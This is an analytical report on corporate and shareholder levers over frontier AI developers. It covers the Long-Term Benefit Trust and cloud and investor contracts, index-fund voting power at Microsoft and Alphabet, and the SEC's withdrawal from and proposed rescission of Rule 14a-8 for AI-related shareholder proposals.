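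Four of the Trust's five seats were filled in October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi called the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That description fits the four trustees, none of whom made a career in AI safety research, although the prospectus lists it first among the fields of expertise the Trust should have.

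Originally, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. thezvi reads the 2026 structure as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Employees vote on such matters through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The Trust is therefore well protected against Amazon, Google and stock-market investors, but less well protected against the people who run Anthropic.

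For people worried about AI risk, this protection from shareholders has advantages and disadvantages. Index funds can't make Anthropic more cautious, but investors who want faster growth can't outvote the founders either. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its public purpose may lead it to delay or give up opportunities at a cost to shareholders. The structure allows this, but leaves the founders and directors to decide when the public benefit justifies that cost.

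### Nvidia as supplier and investor

In November 2025, Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Both also bought shares in the private sale alongside Anthropic's listing. The main terms Business Standard reported for the November deal concerned money and computing capacity, and none gave Nvidia a say over Anthropic's models.

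Besides owning shares in AI developers, Nvidia makes chips that they use to train their models. But it sells most of those chips to cloud companies, which rent them out, so the control they give it over developers is mostly indirect. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud firms, Nscale and Lambda. It also trains on chips that Google and Amazon designed. If Nvidia tried to make its sales conditional on safety tests, it would have to impose the condition through its customers, and Anthropic could move some of its work to other chips.

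Nvidia can sell its shares. Khaleej Times reported that those from the private sale have no lock-up, so Nvidia could have sold them immediately. Selling for safety reasons would attract attention if Nvidia announced the reason, but it would also end whatever influence its ownership brings.

### What a parent's board could still do

A listed company that can't vote at a developer can still attach conditions to the money, computing power or access to customers it provides. Its board could ask for outside testing, for example, or for prompt reports of serious incidents. This works less well when the developer can easily get the same things elsewhere.

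Offering new capital now gives investors little influence over Anthropic. Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions, and $10 billion of that remained after it bought about $10 billion of shares in November, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Leaving aside what it spent or raised in between, Google's remaining $10 billion would add only 4% to that total of nearly $250 billion.

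OpenAI still depends on private investors, so one of them could probably ask for more control over it. No listed company is publicly known to have made an investment in either developer conditional on a safety measure.

Cloud contracts involve larger sums. Anthropic has committed to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion, whether or not it uses the computing power. These commitments total $252 billion, more than half of the roughly $450 billion it owed under cloud agreements in the draft prospectus. thezvi puts its total computing commitments at about $800 billion.

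Anthropic has to pay under its cloud contracts, most of which can't be cancelled. But a cloud company that cut Anthropic off would put revenue at risk, along with the value of any Anthropic shares it owns. Anthropic has three large suppliers, so it could also carry on with the other two, at least for a while.

A safety clause would be most practical in a new contract or a renewal, when Anthropic needs capacity and the supplier hasn't yet committed it. The supplier could then require an outside test before providing the largest chip clusters. No cloud company is publicly known to have restricted a frontier developer's training on safety grounds.

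Listed companies have more influence over deployment. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell other developers' models to their cloud customers, and each could refuse to offer a model until it had passed certain tests. The developer could still release the model itself, but would lose sales. In 2025, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon's and Google's platforms.

Control over deployment is the power with the clearest record of use for safety, but that record is not encouraging. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before either company released them. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. A listed company's control over deployment therefore helps only if the company is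 at least as cautious as the developer.

Finally, a parent's board could publish which safety tests it saw before investing, who reviewed them and what would make it withhold further money. It would not need the developer's permission to describe its own process, although confidentiality terms would limit what it could reveal about the models. No listed investor is publicly known to have issued such an account for OpenAI or Anthropic.

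Shareholders would learn more from such disclosure about OpenAI than about Anthropic, because Anthropic now has to report publicly and OpenAI doesn't. Disclosure is also the simplest thing for shareholders to request, because Microsoft's board can explain on its own how Microsoft assessed OpenAI's safety, whereas Microsoft would have to persuade OpenAI to change its training.

In the table below, "full" means the listed company's board can decide on training, release and safety policy. "Contractual" means the company has agreements it could use as leverage but no authority over those decisions. "None found" means the published terms show neither, though private contracts may contain undisclosed rights.

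| Developer | Listed company | Strength of control | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Full | Unit of the company |
| Meta's AI laboratories | Meta | Full | Unit of the company |
| In-house teams at Microsoft and Amazon | Microsoft and Amazon | Full | Part of each company |
| xAI | SpaceX | Full | Part of the company |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | Contractual | Technology licence and cloud contract; the OpenAI Foundation appoints the board |
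| Anthropic | Amazon | Contractual | Cloud contract and sales through its platform; non-voting shares |
| Anthropic | Alphabet | Contractual | Cloud contract, sales through its platform and remaining financing; non-voting shares |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Contractual | Cloud contract; small shareholding |
| Anthropic | Nvidia | None found | Small shareholding; supplies chips mostly through cloud companies |

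## How much voting power do index funds have at these companies?

The Big Three hold about a fifth of Microsoft's shares and votes. They hold a similar fraction of Alphabet's stock but only about 8% of its votes, because the founders own shares that carry ten votes each. Index managers could decide a close vote at Microsoft, and probably at Amazon and Nvidia, but they can't win any vote at Alphabet or Meta that the founders oppose.

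### What the Big Three hold

Before its annual meeting, a US company publishes a proxy statement, which describes the items on the ballot and lists the holders that the company knows own more than 5% of a class of voting shares. These lists can be badly out of date. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists BlackRock as holding 6.1% of the ordinary Class A shares and 2.5% of the votes, based on a form that BlackRock filed in February 2024.

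Vanguard is larger, but the main table omits it. After an internal reorganization in January 2026, the parent company no longer counts as the owner of shares its subsidiaries manage, and the subsidiaries will report their holdings separately. Alphabet did not know how much any of the subsidiaries held. A footnote gives only Vanguard's holding in early 2024, which would have come to 8.5% of Class A shares and 3.5% of the votes. State Street doesn't appear at all, presumably because it holds less than 5%.

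According to newer figures in PortfolioSavvy's *Security Snapshot*, Vanguard held 529 million Class A shares and BlackRock 442 million at the end of 2025. HoldingsIntel valued State Street's holding in early 2026 at $65.1 billion, about half of BlackRock's $128.5 billion, which suggests that State Street held about 224 million shares. Together, the three would then hold about 1,195 million shares, or 20.5% of Class A shares and 8.4% of all votes.

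Microsoft has a single class of common stock, so a holder's share of the stock is also its share of the votes. A market-data page, *Microsoft Corporation (MSFT)*, lists Vanguard at 9.67%, BlackRock at 8.09% and State Street at 4.12%, a total of 21.9%. Simply Wall St has similar figures for BlackRock and State Street but gives 7.12% for Vanguard Capital Management, one of Vanguard's subsidiaries, which lowers the total to 19.6%. Other parts of Vanguard probably manage most of the shares that make up the difference. Geode Capital, which runs index funds for Fidelity, holds about another 2.6%.

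The split at Vanguard also affects its voting. Vanguard Capital Management has had its own stewardship team since 2026, and Vanguard says this team votes on behalf of its global index strategies. Another team votes most of the remaining US holdings. The two teams could vote differently on the same proposal, so 9.67% is the most Vanguard could bring to one side of a vote at Microsoft.

For the other companies, a rough estimate is possible because an index fund usually owns about the same fraction of the freely traded shares of every company in its index. If the Big Three hold a fifth of Microsoft, they should hold about a fifth of Nvidia and somewhat less of Amazon, whose founder still owns a large block. At Meta, they should have about a fifth of the votes that don't belong to founders.

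| Company | Big Three's share of the stock | Big Three's share of the votes | Founders' share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20% to 22% | 20% to 22% | No controlling founder |
| Nvidia | Roughly 20% (estimate) | Roughly 20% (estimate) | Less than half |
| Amazon | Somewhat under 20% (estimate) | Somewhat under 20% (estimate) | Less than half |
| Alphabet | About 19% (estimate) | 8.4% | 52.7% |
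| Meta | Somewhat under 20% (estimate) | About 8% (estimate) | 60.8% |

The 19% for Alphabet assumes that the Big Three hold its non-voting shares in the same proportion as its Class A shares.

### Shares that the managers hold but don't vote

An asset manager doesn't vote every share it reports, because some belong to pension funds and other large clients that keep the votes. In *Institutional Ownership Overstates Voting Power*, Brav and Li (2026) measured the difference.

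Brav and Li combined two sets of filings. Managers with more than $100 million in US-listed securities report their holdings every quarter on Form 13F. Since 2024 they have also had to report on Form N-PX how they voted on executive pay, including the number of shares they voted. For each manager and company, Brav and Li divided the shares voted by the shares held at the end of the quarter before the record date, the date that determines who may vote. A manager that reports 100 million shares and votes 73 million has a ratio of 73%. The sample covers 2,857 US companies that held a pay vote between July 2023 and June 2024.

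The average ratio was 77% among managers that voted at all and 73% for the Big Three. At the largest third of companies, the ten biggest institutional investors together owned about 45% of the shares but cast votes equal to only about 38%.

Managers sometimes lend shares to other investors and lose the votes while the loan lasts, but Brav and Li found that this explained little of the gap. To check whether managers had bought or sold shares between the quarter's end and the record date, they looked only at meetings where the two dates were within ten days of each other, and the pattern stayed much the same. A manager's contracts with clients, which settle in advance who holds the votes, best predicted whether it voted. About 76% of the investment advisers that accept voting authority from clients reported votes directly, while hardly any of those with a policy against voting did.

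The estimates come from votes on pay, but they probably apply to votes on AI too, since the contracts normally cover a whole account rather than a single proposal, and managers did not vote noticeably more of their shares when a result was close. Record-keeping is a bigger worry, because BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street report votes through many affiliated companies. Brav and Li had to match each affiliate to its parent, and any they missed would make the ratio too low. In the 2024 filing that Alphabet used, BlackRock reported sole voting power over 321 million of its 357 million Class A shares, or 90%.

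Clients who keep their votes often don't use them. Brav and Li estimate that clients vote only about half of the shares their managers leave unvoted. The rest go unvoted and don't affect the result.

BlackRock launched Voting Choice, a programme for clients who want a different voting policy, in January 2022. It covers $923 billion, or 10.5% of the $8.79 trillion that BlackRock manages in index strategies for shares. Another $208 billion follows a separate climate policy, which applies only to funds and accounts that opted for it. BlackRock's standard policy therefore decides the votes on the remaining 87% or so. The gap that Brav and Li measured probably already includes some of the votes that clients control, so subtracting both would count those votes twice.

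Passing votes to clients could also change the results. Brav and Li found that management won more support on pay at companies where institutions voted more of the shares they reported, and that close votes were rarer there. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with large asset managers siding with management more often than their clients would.

### How turnout raises the managers' share

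Low turnout works in the managers' favour. Suppose a company has 100 votes and index managers hold 20 of them. If shareholders cast only 80 votes in total, including all 20 of the managers', the managers have 25% of the votes cast. Allowing for shares that the managers don't vote, the general formula is

share of votes cast = share of votes held × fraction the managers vote ÷ turnout

At Microsoft, the Big Three hold 21.9% of the shares and, on Brav and Li's average, would vote 73% of those, or 16% of all shares. That would be about 23% of the votes cast if turnout were 70%, 20% if it were 80%, and 18% if it were 90%. The managers' share of the stock is therefore a fair guide to their share of the votes cast, because the shares they don't vote are roughly offset by those that other holders don't vote.

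Turnout depends on which votes the company counts. Many small investors hold shares through a broker and never say how they want to vote. The broker may vote these shares on routine items such as the choice of auditor, but not on shareholder proposals, where the shares become "broker non-votes". Shareholder proposals at Microsoft's 2025 meeting needed a majority of votes cast, and neither abstentions nor broker non-votes affected the outcome, according to Microsoft (2025). Alphabet also leaves out broker non-votes but includes abstentions in the total, so an abstention there has the same effect as a vote against.

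### Alphabet's ten-vote shares

Alphabet has three classes of shares. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, an analysis by a data vendor, gives the number of each on 6 April 2026, the record date for the June meeting.

| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Share of all stock | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, listed | 5,824 million | 1 | 48.1% | 41.1% |
| B, not listed | 836 million | 10 | 6.9% | 58.9% |
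| C, listed | 5,456 million | 0 | 45.0% | 0% |

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, own most of Alphabet's Class B shares. Page has 27.4% of the company's votes and Brin has 25.3%, so they have a majority when they vote the same way.

Index funds usually hold both of Alphabet's listed share classes, and nearly half of the shares in those classes carry no votes. A fund can therefore own a large stake in Alphabet without having much voting power.

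The founders' majority can last a long time. A Class B share turns into a Class A share when its owner sells it, so outsiders can't buy ten-vote shares. Alphabet can also pay employees in Class C shares without weakening the founders' control. Selling new voting shares to the public makes little difference. Class B would still carry 58.83% of the votes after an offering later in 2026, according to Alphabet's prospectus (2026).

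### What the founders' votes did in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, Alphabet's shareholders voted on a proposal for a report on AI-generated misinformation. Alphabet's *2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026) records 1,146 million votes for it out of 12,370 million, or 9.3%. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) gives the same totals, taken from the Form 8-K in which Alphabet officially reported the results to the SEC on 11 June.

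Alphabet doesn't publish results by share class, so support among outside shareholders has to be estimated. The usual method assumes that Class B owners voted all their shares against the proposal, in line with the board. Subtracting their 8,358 million votes from the votes against gives an estimate of how Class A shareholders voted.

| | As voted | Without Class B |
|---|---|---|
| For | 1,146 million | 1,146 million |
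| Against | 11,180 million | 2,822 million |
| Abstained | 45 million | 45 million |
| Total | 12,370 million | 4,013 million |
| Support | 9.3% | 28.6% |

Support from outsiders was thus about three times the published figure, though still well short of a majority.

By the same numbers, if outside shareholders had cast all 4,013 million of the other votes in favour, support would have been 4,013 ÷ 12,370, or about 32%. That figure is low partly because only 69% of Class A votes counted towards the total, assuming Class B voted in full. If every Class A shareholder had voted for the proposal, support would still have reached only 41%.

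The data vendor calls its method conservative, but for a shareholder proposal the method gives the highest outside support that the count allows. The estimate would be lower if some Class B shares went unvoted, because more of the votes against must then have come from Class A. It would also be lower if some Class B shares voted for the proposal, because fewer of the votes in favour would then have come from Class A.

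Alphabet's directors and executives own 92.2% of Class B, and they probably followed the board's advice. The remaining 7.8% carries about 654 million votes. If the owners of those shares didn't vote, support among the other voters was 24.6% instead of 28.6%. If they all voted for the proposal, that support was about 12%, though there is no sign that they did.

The ceiling makes the usual rules of thumb almost useless at Alphabet, where a proposal would have needed about 92% of the outside votes to reach Glass Lewis's 30% threshold in June.

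Outsiders have no more power in director elections. With all Class B shares voted for them, nominees would have received about 68% of the June vote even if every outside shareholder had opposed them. John Hennessy, who chairs the board, received 85.0% of the vote, and an estimated 53.8% without Class B. That estimate is the lowest possible figure for a candidate the board supports, so his actual support among outsiders may have been somewhat higher.

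### The proposals for one vote per share

Alphabet's shareholders also voted in June 2026 on a proposal to give every share one vote within seven years. It received 31.2% of the vote, and a similar proposal at Meta received 26.5%, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). A majority of independent shareholders supported the change at both companies.

At Alphabet, the proposal received 3,847 million votes, which is about 96% of the independent vote when Class B is removed from the total. It received 31.1% of all votes, counting abstentions, just under the 32% ceiling. Even if the Class B owners outside the board and management all voted for it, about 80% of the Class A votes must have been in favour.

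Glass Lewis doesn't give the exact level of independent support at Meta, but its other figures allow an estimate. Founders control 60.8% of Meta's votes, leaving 39.2% for everyone else. If everyone voted and the founders voted against, 26.5% support overall means that about 68% of the other votes (26.5 ÷ 39.2) were in favour. Lower turnout among outsiders raises this estimate, because they then account for a smaller share of the votes cast. If only 69% of the outside votes were cast, as at Alphabet, independent support was about 86%.

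Meta shareholders also voted on a proposal for the company to publish its voting results by share class, which would make such estimates unnecessary. Independent shareholders cast nearly half of their votes in favor.

A change to one vote per share would increase index managers' influence at Alphabet far more than winning any single vote on AI. Class B would carry 6.9% of the votes instead of 58.9%, and the Big Three would have about 19%, nearly as much as they have at Microsoft. But the proposal can't pass without votes from the Class B holders who would lose control, and they have little reason to agree. Alphabet's board opposed it, saying the present structure gives the company strategic flexibility.

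Alphabet's outside shareholders voted almost unanimously for equal votes, which also shows that they will oppose the board when they think their own rights are at stake. They gave the proposal for a misinformation report less than a third as much support, so the founders' votes can't be the only reason it failed.

### Where index managers could decide the result

No founder has a majority at Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia, so the result depends on how index managers and other shareholders vote. It is a weighted average:

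result = m × a + (1 − m) × r

Here *m* is the managers' share of the votes cast, *a* is the fraction of their votes in favour, and *r* is the level of support among everyone else. If the managers all switch from against to for, *a* goes from 0 to 1 and the result rises by exactly *m*. With *m* at 20%, the estimate for Microsoft, the possible results look like this:

| Support among everyone else | Result if the Big Three vote against | Result if the Big Three vote for |
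|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 10% | 30% |
| 37.5% | 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 62.5% | 50% | 70% |

The Big Three decide whether a proposal passes only when support among other shareholders is between 37.5% and 62.5%. Most environmental and social proposals are far from that range. If the Big Three had all opposed a proposal with the median support of 6.7%, switching their votes would raise its support to about 27%. It would still fail, but the board would find it much harder to dismiss.

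The same arithmetic applies to director elections. If the Big Three all voted against one of Microsoft's directors, they would need a little over 37.5% of the other votes to deny that director a majority.

The managers decide separately how to vote. BlackRock alone would move a result at Microsoft by about 7 percentage points, and State Street alone would move it by about 4. The table therefore shows the most that the three could do together, and the effect would be smaller if one of them, or one of Vanguard's two teams, voted the other way.

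For a company with a controlling founder, the formula needs another term. If *f* is the founders' share of the votes cast and they vote against, then

result = m × a + (1 − f − m) × r

At Alphabet's June meeting, Class B shares made up about 68% of the votes cast. If the Big Three voted 73% of their shares, they cast about 7% of the votes. If they all opposed the misinformation report, switching their votes would have raised total support from 9.3% to about 16%, and support among outside shareholders from 29% to about 50%.

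## Which AI proposals are allowed onto the ballot?

Index managers can vote on an AI proposal only if it reaches the ballot. Since 1942, an SEC rule now called Rule 14a-8 has required US companies to include shareholder proposals that meet certain conditions in their proxy materials. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the rule. The SEC had not taken a final vote by early December, so the rule still applied. But SEC staff had stopped telling companies whether they could leave a proposal out.

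The original argument for the rule was about disclosure. The SEC thought a company's proxy materials would mislead shareholders if they omitted a proposal that management knew would be raised at the meeting (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Most shareholders vote by proxy before the meeting, so they would otherwise have no chance to vote on the proposal.

### Who may file a proposal

The current filing requirements come from the SEC's *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds Under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* (2020). A shareholder needs to have held one of these amounts of the company's stock:

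- $2,000 for at least three years
- $15,000 for at least two years
- $25,000 for at least one year

Shareholders can't pool their holdings to reach these amounts. Each person may submit only one proposal per meeting and must offer to discuss it with the company. The proposal, including its supporting argument, can be up to 500 words long.

Savers in index funds can't file shareholder proposals, and BlackRock doesn't file them, so AI proposals come mostly from campaign groups, unions, pension funds and individuals who own shares directly. The filers disagree politically. As You Sow, an environmental group, and the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, have both filed AI proposals at large technology companies.

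A company that receives a proposal can put it on the ballot, exclude it, or persuade the filer to withdraw it. To exclude it, the company must notify the filer and the SEC 80 calendar days before filing its proxy materials, as Patomak's *A New Chapter for Shareholder Proposals* explains. The company normally also has to show that one of 13 grounds for exclusion applies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026).

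Until November 2025, a company that wanted to leave a shareholder proposal off its ballot usually asked SEC staff for a no-action letter, in which the staff said they would not recommend enforcement if it did so. These letters didn't bind the courts, but companies and the shareholders who filed proposals generally accepted the staff's answer as final.

### The ordinary business exclusion

The most important ground for AI proposals is "ordinary business". This exclusion stops shareholders from using the ballot to make routine management decisions. SEC staff traditionally looked at two things:

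- **Subject.** Hiring, choosing suppliers and designing products are ordinary business. A proposal about one of them can still qualify if it raises a policy issue significant enough to go beyond daily management.
- **Level of detail.** Even a proposal on a significant issue fails if it micromanages the company, for example by prescribing detailed methods or deadlines.

A proposal about which AI model a company sells is easier to exclude because it concerns a product. To stay on the ballot, it has to raise a wider issue and leave managers room to decide how to respond. In January 2024, SEC staff refused to let Apple and Disney exclude proposals from the AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, that asked for reports on the companies' use of AI and any ethical guidelines they had adopted. The staff found that the proposals went beyond ordinary business and did not micromanage the companies.

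A proposal to restrict a product can also get onto the ballot. In 2019 SEC staff refused to let Amazon exclude a proposal asking it to stop selling its facial recognition software to governments unless the board found that the sales didn't harm civil rights. A request that Alphabet run a named set of safety tests on every model by a fixed date would probably be easier to exclude, because it leaves managers little choice.

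Companies have rarely kept AI proposals off the ballot. In *The 2026 Proxy Season*, Zepralka, Perry and colleagues (2026) counted 12 such proposals in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 20 in 2026, and about 90% of them went to a vote. Filers may have withdrawn some of the other five or so.

A company may also exclude a proposal that it has already "substantially implemented", a ground that could matter more as AI developers publish more safety policies. A developer with a published safety framework can argue that shareholders are asking for something they already have. In *Statement On Proposed Amendments To Rule 14a-8* (2022), Gensler, then the SEC's chair, supported a narrower test, under which the company must have implemented the proposal's "essential elements". The SEC withdrew the proposed change in 2025.

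### How much support a proposal needs to return

A company can exclude a proposal on substantially the same subject as an earlier one that got too little support. The support required rises with the number of times shareholders have voted on the subject in the past five years, and the exclusion lasts for about three years after the latest vote.

The rule counts founders' votes like any others. At Alphabet's June 2026 meeting, where outside shareholders cast about 32% of the votes, a proposal that every Class B owner voted against would have needed this much support from everyone else:

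| Earlier votes in five years | Support needed at the latest vote | Outside support needed at Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 15% |
| Two | 15% | 46% |
| Three or more | 25% | 77% |

This already affects a National Legal and Policy Center proposal that asked Alphabet to report on the risks of using outside data improperly to train AI. By Glass Lewis's figures, the proposal received 12.4% of the vote in 2025 and 12.3% in 2026. It needed 15% after two votes, so Alphabet could exclude it at the next three annual meetings, even though, on the same assumption, about 38% of outside shareholders supported it. Meta could also exclude its version, which received 10.2%.

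At Amazon, which has no such share structure, a proposal about data centres and climate targets received 20.1% of the vote in 2025 and 18.4% in 2026. If those were its only two votes, it can return to the ballot, but it would need 25% in a third vote to return again.

### How SEC staff withdrew from the process

In November 2021, the SEC staff made the ordinary business exclusion harder to use, without any change to the text of the rule. If a proposal raised an issue with a broad societal impact, a company could no longer exclude it just because the issue wasn't especially important to that company. According to SEC commissioner Uyeda's *Remarks At The Society For Corporate Governance 2023 National Conference* (2023), the staff agreed with 40% of companies' ordinary business arguments and rejected 25% in the year before the change. In the year after, the staff agreed with 23% and rejected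 54%.

The staff reversed this policy in February 2025 with Staff Legal Bulletin 14M. The test became whether an issue mattered to the particular company, according to Compliance Chief 360's *SEC Rescinds Guidelines, Easing Shareholder Proposal Exclusions*. The bulletin also restored older guidance on micromanagement, and companies asked to exclude many more proposals, according to Grogan-Fenn (2025), in *Shareholder Setback*.

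The company-specific test probably makes AI proposals easier to defend at Alphabet than at a supermarket, because AI is plainly important to Alphabet. But Alphabet can argue that decisions about its main technology are its managers' job. The National Legal and Policy Center tried to satisfy both versions of the test in its data proposal by asking about risks to "operations and finances, and to public welfare".

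During the government shutdown that began in October 2025, Microsoft excluded investor John Chevedden's proposal for an independent chairman without waiting for the SEC's reply. Microsoft said he had filed too late, which he disputed. Three of the six shareholder proposals that stayed on Microsoft's ballot that year were about AI.

On 17 November 2025, the staff announced that it would not review most exclusions in the 2026 season, citing limited resources after the shutdown and the large amount of guidance it had already published. It would review only exclusions based on the argument that a proposal was improper under state law. For any other exclusion, a company could state that it had a reasonable basis, and the staff would send a letter saying that it did not object.

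A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) likened this process to a rubber stamp, and a count by Zepralka and colleagues supports the comparison. Of about 191 exclusion notices, companies withdrew 18 and did not ask for a response to 15. SEC staff sent "no objection" letters for the other 158.

The Council of Institutional Investors objected that companies had also benefited from having SEC staff as a referee, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (2026). But on 14 August 2026 the staff stopped sending even the "no objection" letters and dropped the state-law exception, as Keel, May and colleagues report in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* (2026). Companies must still give notice when they exclude a proposal, but the SEC no longer responds.

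This could affect AI proposals because the ordinary business test depends on which issues count as significant. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Withdraws Indefinitely from the Shareholder Proposal Process* quotes the view that companies may now treat a once "extraordinary" issue as ordinary. A company could use that reasoning to exclude an AI proposal like the ones the staff protected in 2024, and the filer would have to go to court to contest the exclusion.

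### What happened in the 2026 season

Zepralka and colleagues counted about 789 shareholder proposals submitted in 2026, down 17% from 951 in 2025. A&O Shearman gives a lower total of 627 but a similar fall of 19%. It reports that social proposals fell from 209 to 141 and environmental ones from 110 to 75, while governance proposals rose by about 21%. A&O Shearman suggests that filers moved to topics that companies would find harder to exclude. The number of AI proposals rose slightly despite the overall decline.

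Companies did not exclude a larger share of the proposals they received. IR Impact's *SEC steps back as proxy referee* (2026) cites Reuters figures showing that 66% of known proposals had reached the ballot by mid-June, up from 59% a year earlier. This doesn't show that filing became easier, because shareholders who expected their proposals to be excluded may not have filed them.

The average also hides differences between proposals. Altiorem's *Shareholder proposals and corporate governance in a season of regulatory uncertainty* found that exclusions fell disproportionately on new and revised proposals. This is a concern for anyone who wants to ask about a new danger, such as loss of control of an AI system.

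Amazon's record shows how much the staff's answers mattered. Glass Lewis reports that Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025. The staff agreed that it could exclude five, filers withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote.

Amazon may have chosen stronger cases for exclusion in 2026, so some of the seven proposals might have been excluded under the old system too. The seven also cover all topics and may include none about AI. Still, Amazon was unusual among the large technology companies. Alphabet gave notice of one exclusion in both 2025 and 2026, while Meta gave notice of two in 2025 and none in 2026.

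Some filers went to court. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) counted five lawsuits in one month, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years. By the end of the season there were six. Three were settled, two ended essentially in the companies' favor, and one ended in the filer's favor.

In one of these cases, New York pension funds sued AT&T for excluding a request for workforce diversity data on the grounds that it concerned ordinary business. AT&T soon settled and put the proposal on its ballot. Unlike a large pension fund, an individual with $2,000 of stock usually can't afford to sue.

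### The proposal to abolish Rule 14a-8

On 16 September 2026, the SEC published *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals*, which would leave shareholder proposals to state law and each company's governing documents. The plan also covers investment funds, so investors in an index fund would also lose the federal right to put a proposal on the fund's own ballot.

The SEC's main argument is that Congress gave it power over how companies solicit proxies but not over which subjects shareholders may vote on, which is a matter for the states. SEC chair Atkins (2026) argued in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4* that higher ownership thresholds or a clearer ordinary business test wouldn't solve this problem, because the SEC would still be making judgments that belong to the states.

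The SEC also argues that the rule has worked badly. Mondaq's *The SEC's Proposals For The Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the original rule: proposals would be cheap and few, management or shareholders would generally support them, and state law would make clear which ones were proper. The SEC says none of these held. It adds that activists use the threat of a proposal as a bargaining tool, and that the internet has made it cheaper for them to contact shareholders directly.

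Atkins had earlier complained that one person was responsible for about 41% of the proposals that went to a vote in the 2025–2026 season, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*.

Critics dispute both arguments. A&O Shearman points out that if the rule exceeds the SEC's authority now, it presumably did so for many of the past 84 years. Thomas DiNapoli, who oversees New York State's retirement funds, said the change would let managers "shield themselves from accountability", according to The Straits Times' *US SEC proposes to end shareholder vote oversight, a blow to reformers*.

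McRitchie, who files proposals himself, objects in *Lobby Day* (2026) that the SEC put a dollar value on savings but not on any benefit. It estimated the savings at $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal. That total, for all companies, is about a thousandth of what Microsoft alone spent on buildings and equipment in one quarter. The cost argument is therefore weak for the companies that receive most AI proposals, though it is stronger for small ones.

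McRitchie's evidence of benefits is also limited. He cites research in which passing a governance proposal was associated with a 1.3% rise in the share price beyond what market movements would explain. But none of the AI proposals in Zepralka and colleagues' count had passed, and a report on AI is quite different from a change to shareholders' rights.

The public comment period closed on 20 November. All three sitting commissioners are Republicans, and Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner expects them to approve the plan, perhaps with small changes, and opponents to challenge it in court (*SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements*, 2026). McRitchie warned that a final vote could come before the 2027 proxy season, but A&O Shearman thinks the change is unlikely to affect that season.

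### What filers could do without the rule

Without Rule 14a-8, a shareholder could still raise a proposal at a meeting where state law and the company's bylaws allow it. But unless state law or the bylaws required the company to include the proposal in its proxy materials, she would have to prepare and distribute her own, as Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) explains. She would also have to meet the bylaws' deadlines, which boards can often change without a shareholder vote.

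A second change in the SEC's plan would make it harder to win votes this way. A company could leave a proposal off its proxy card and still vote on it for the shareholders who return that card. It would have to describe the proposal briefly, say how it intends to vote, and provide a box that shareholders can tick to withhold this power. If a filer asked Amazon's shareholders to support a report on AI risk, anyone who returned Amazon's card without noticing the box would let management vote their shares against the proposal.

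Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner notes that state corporate codes don't address whether advisory shareholder proposals are proper, and that the SEC has traditionally presumed they are. Nearly all AI proposals are advisory, so a state court or legislature that decided such proposals are improper could keep most of them off the ballot.

Texas is the one state to have recently set its own limits, which apply only to listed Texas corporations that adopt them. Filers at those companies could need as much as $1 million in shares, according to Ballotpedia, which is 500 times the lowest federal threshold. They can instead qualify by owning 3% of the voting shares, which would cost billions at a very large company. They must also have held the shares for six months and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes.

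Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia have long been Delaware corporations, and Microsoft is a Washington corporation. The Texas law would apply to these five only if they reincorporated in Texas. It could apply to SpaceX, which became a Texas corporation in 2024. Because Elon Musk holds more than half of SpaceX's votes, anyone filing a proposal there would have to solicit him to reach the 67% threshold.

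Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) counted ten proposals to leave Delaware for Texas in 2026, up from none in 2025. Among all proposals to move to Texas or Nevada since 2024, estimated support from outside shareholders averaged only 43%, but 88% passed, largely because insiders held so many votes. The founders of Alphabet or Meta could probably approve such a move even if most other shareholders opposed it, while the boards of Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia would need much wider support.

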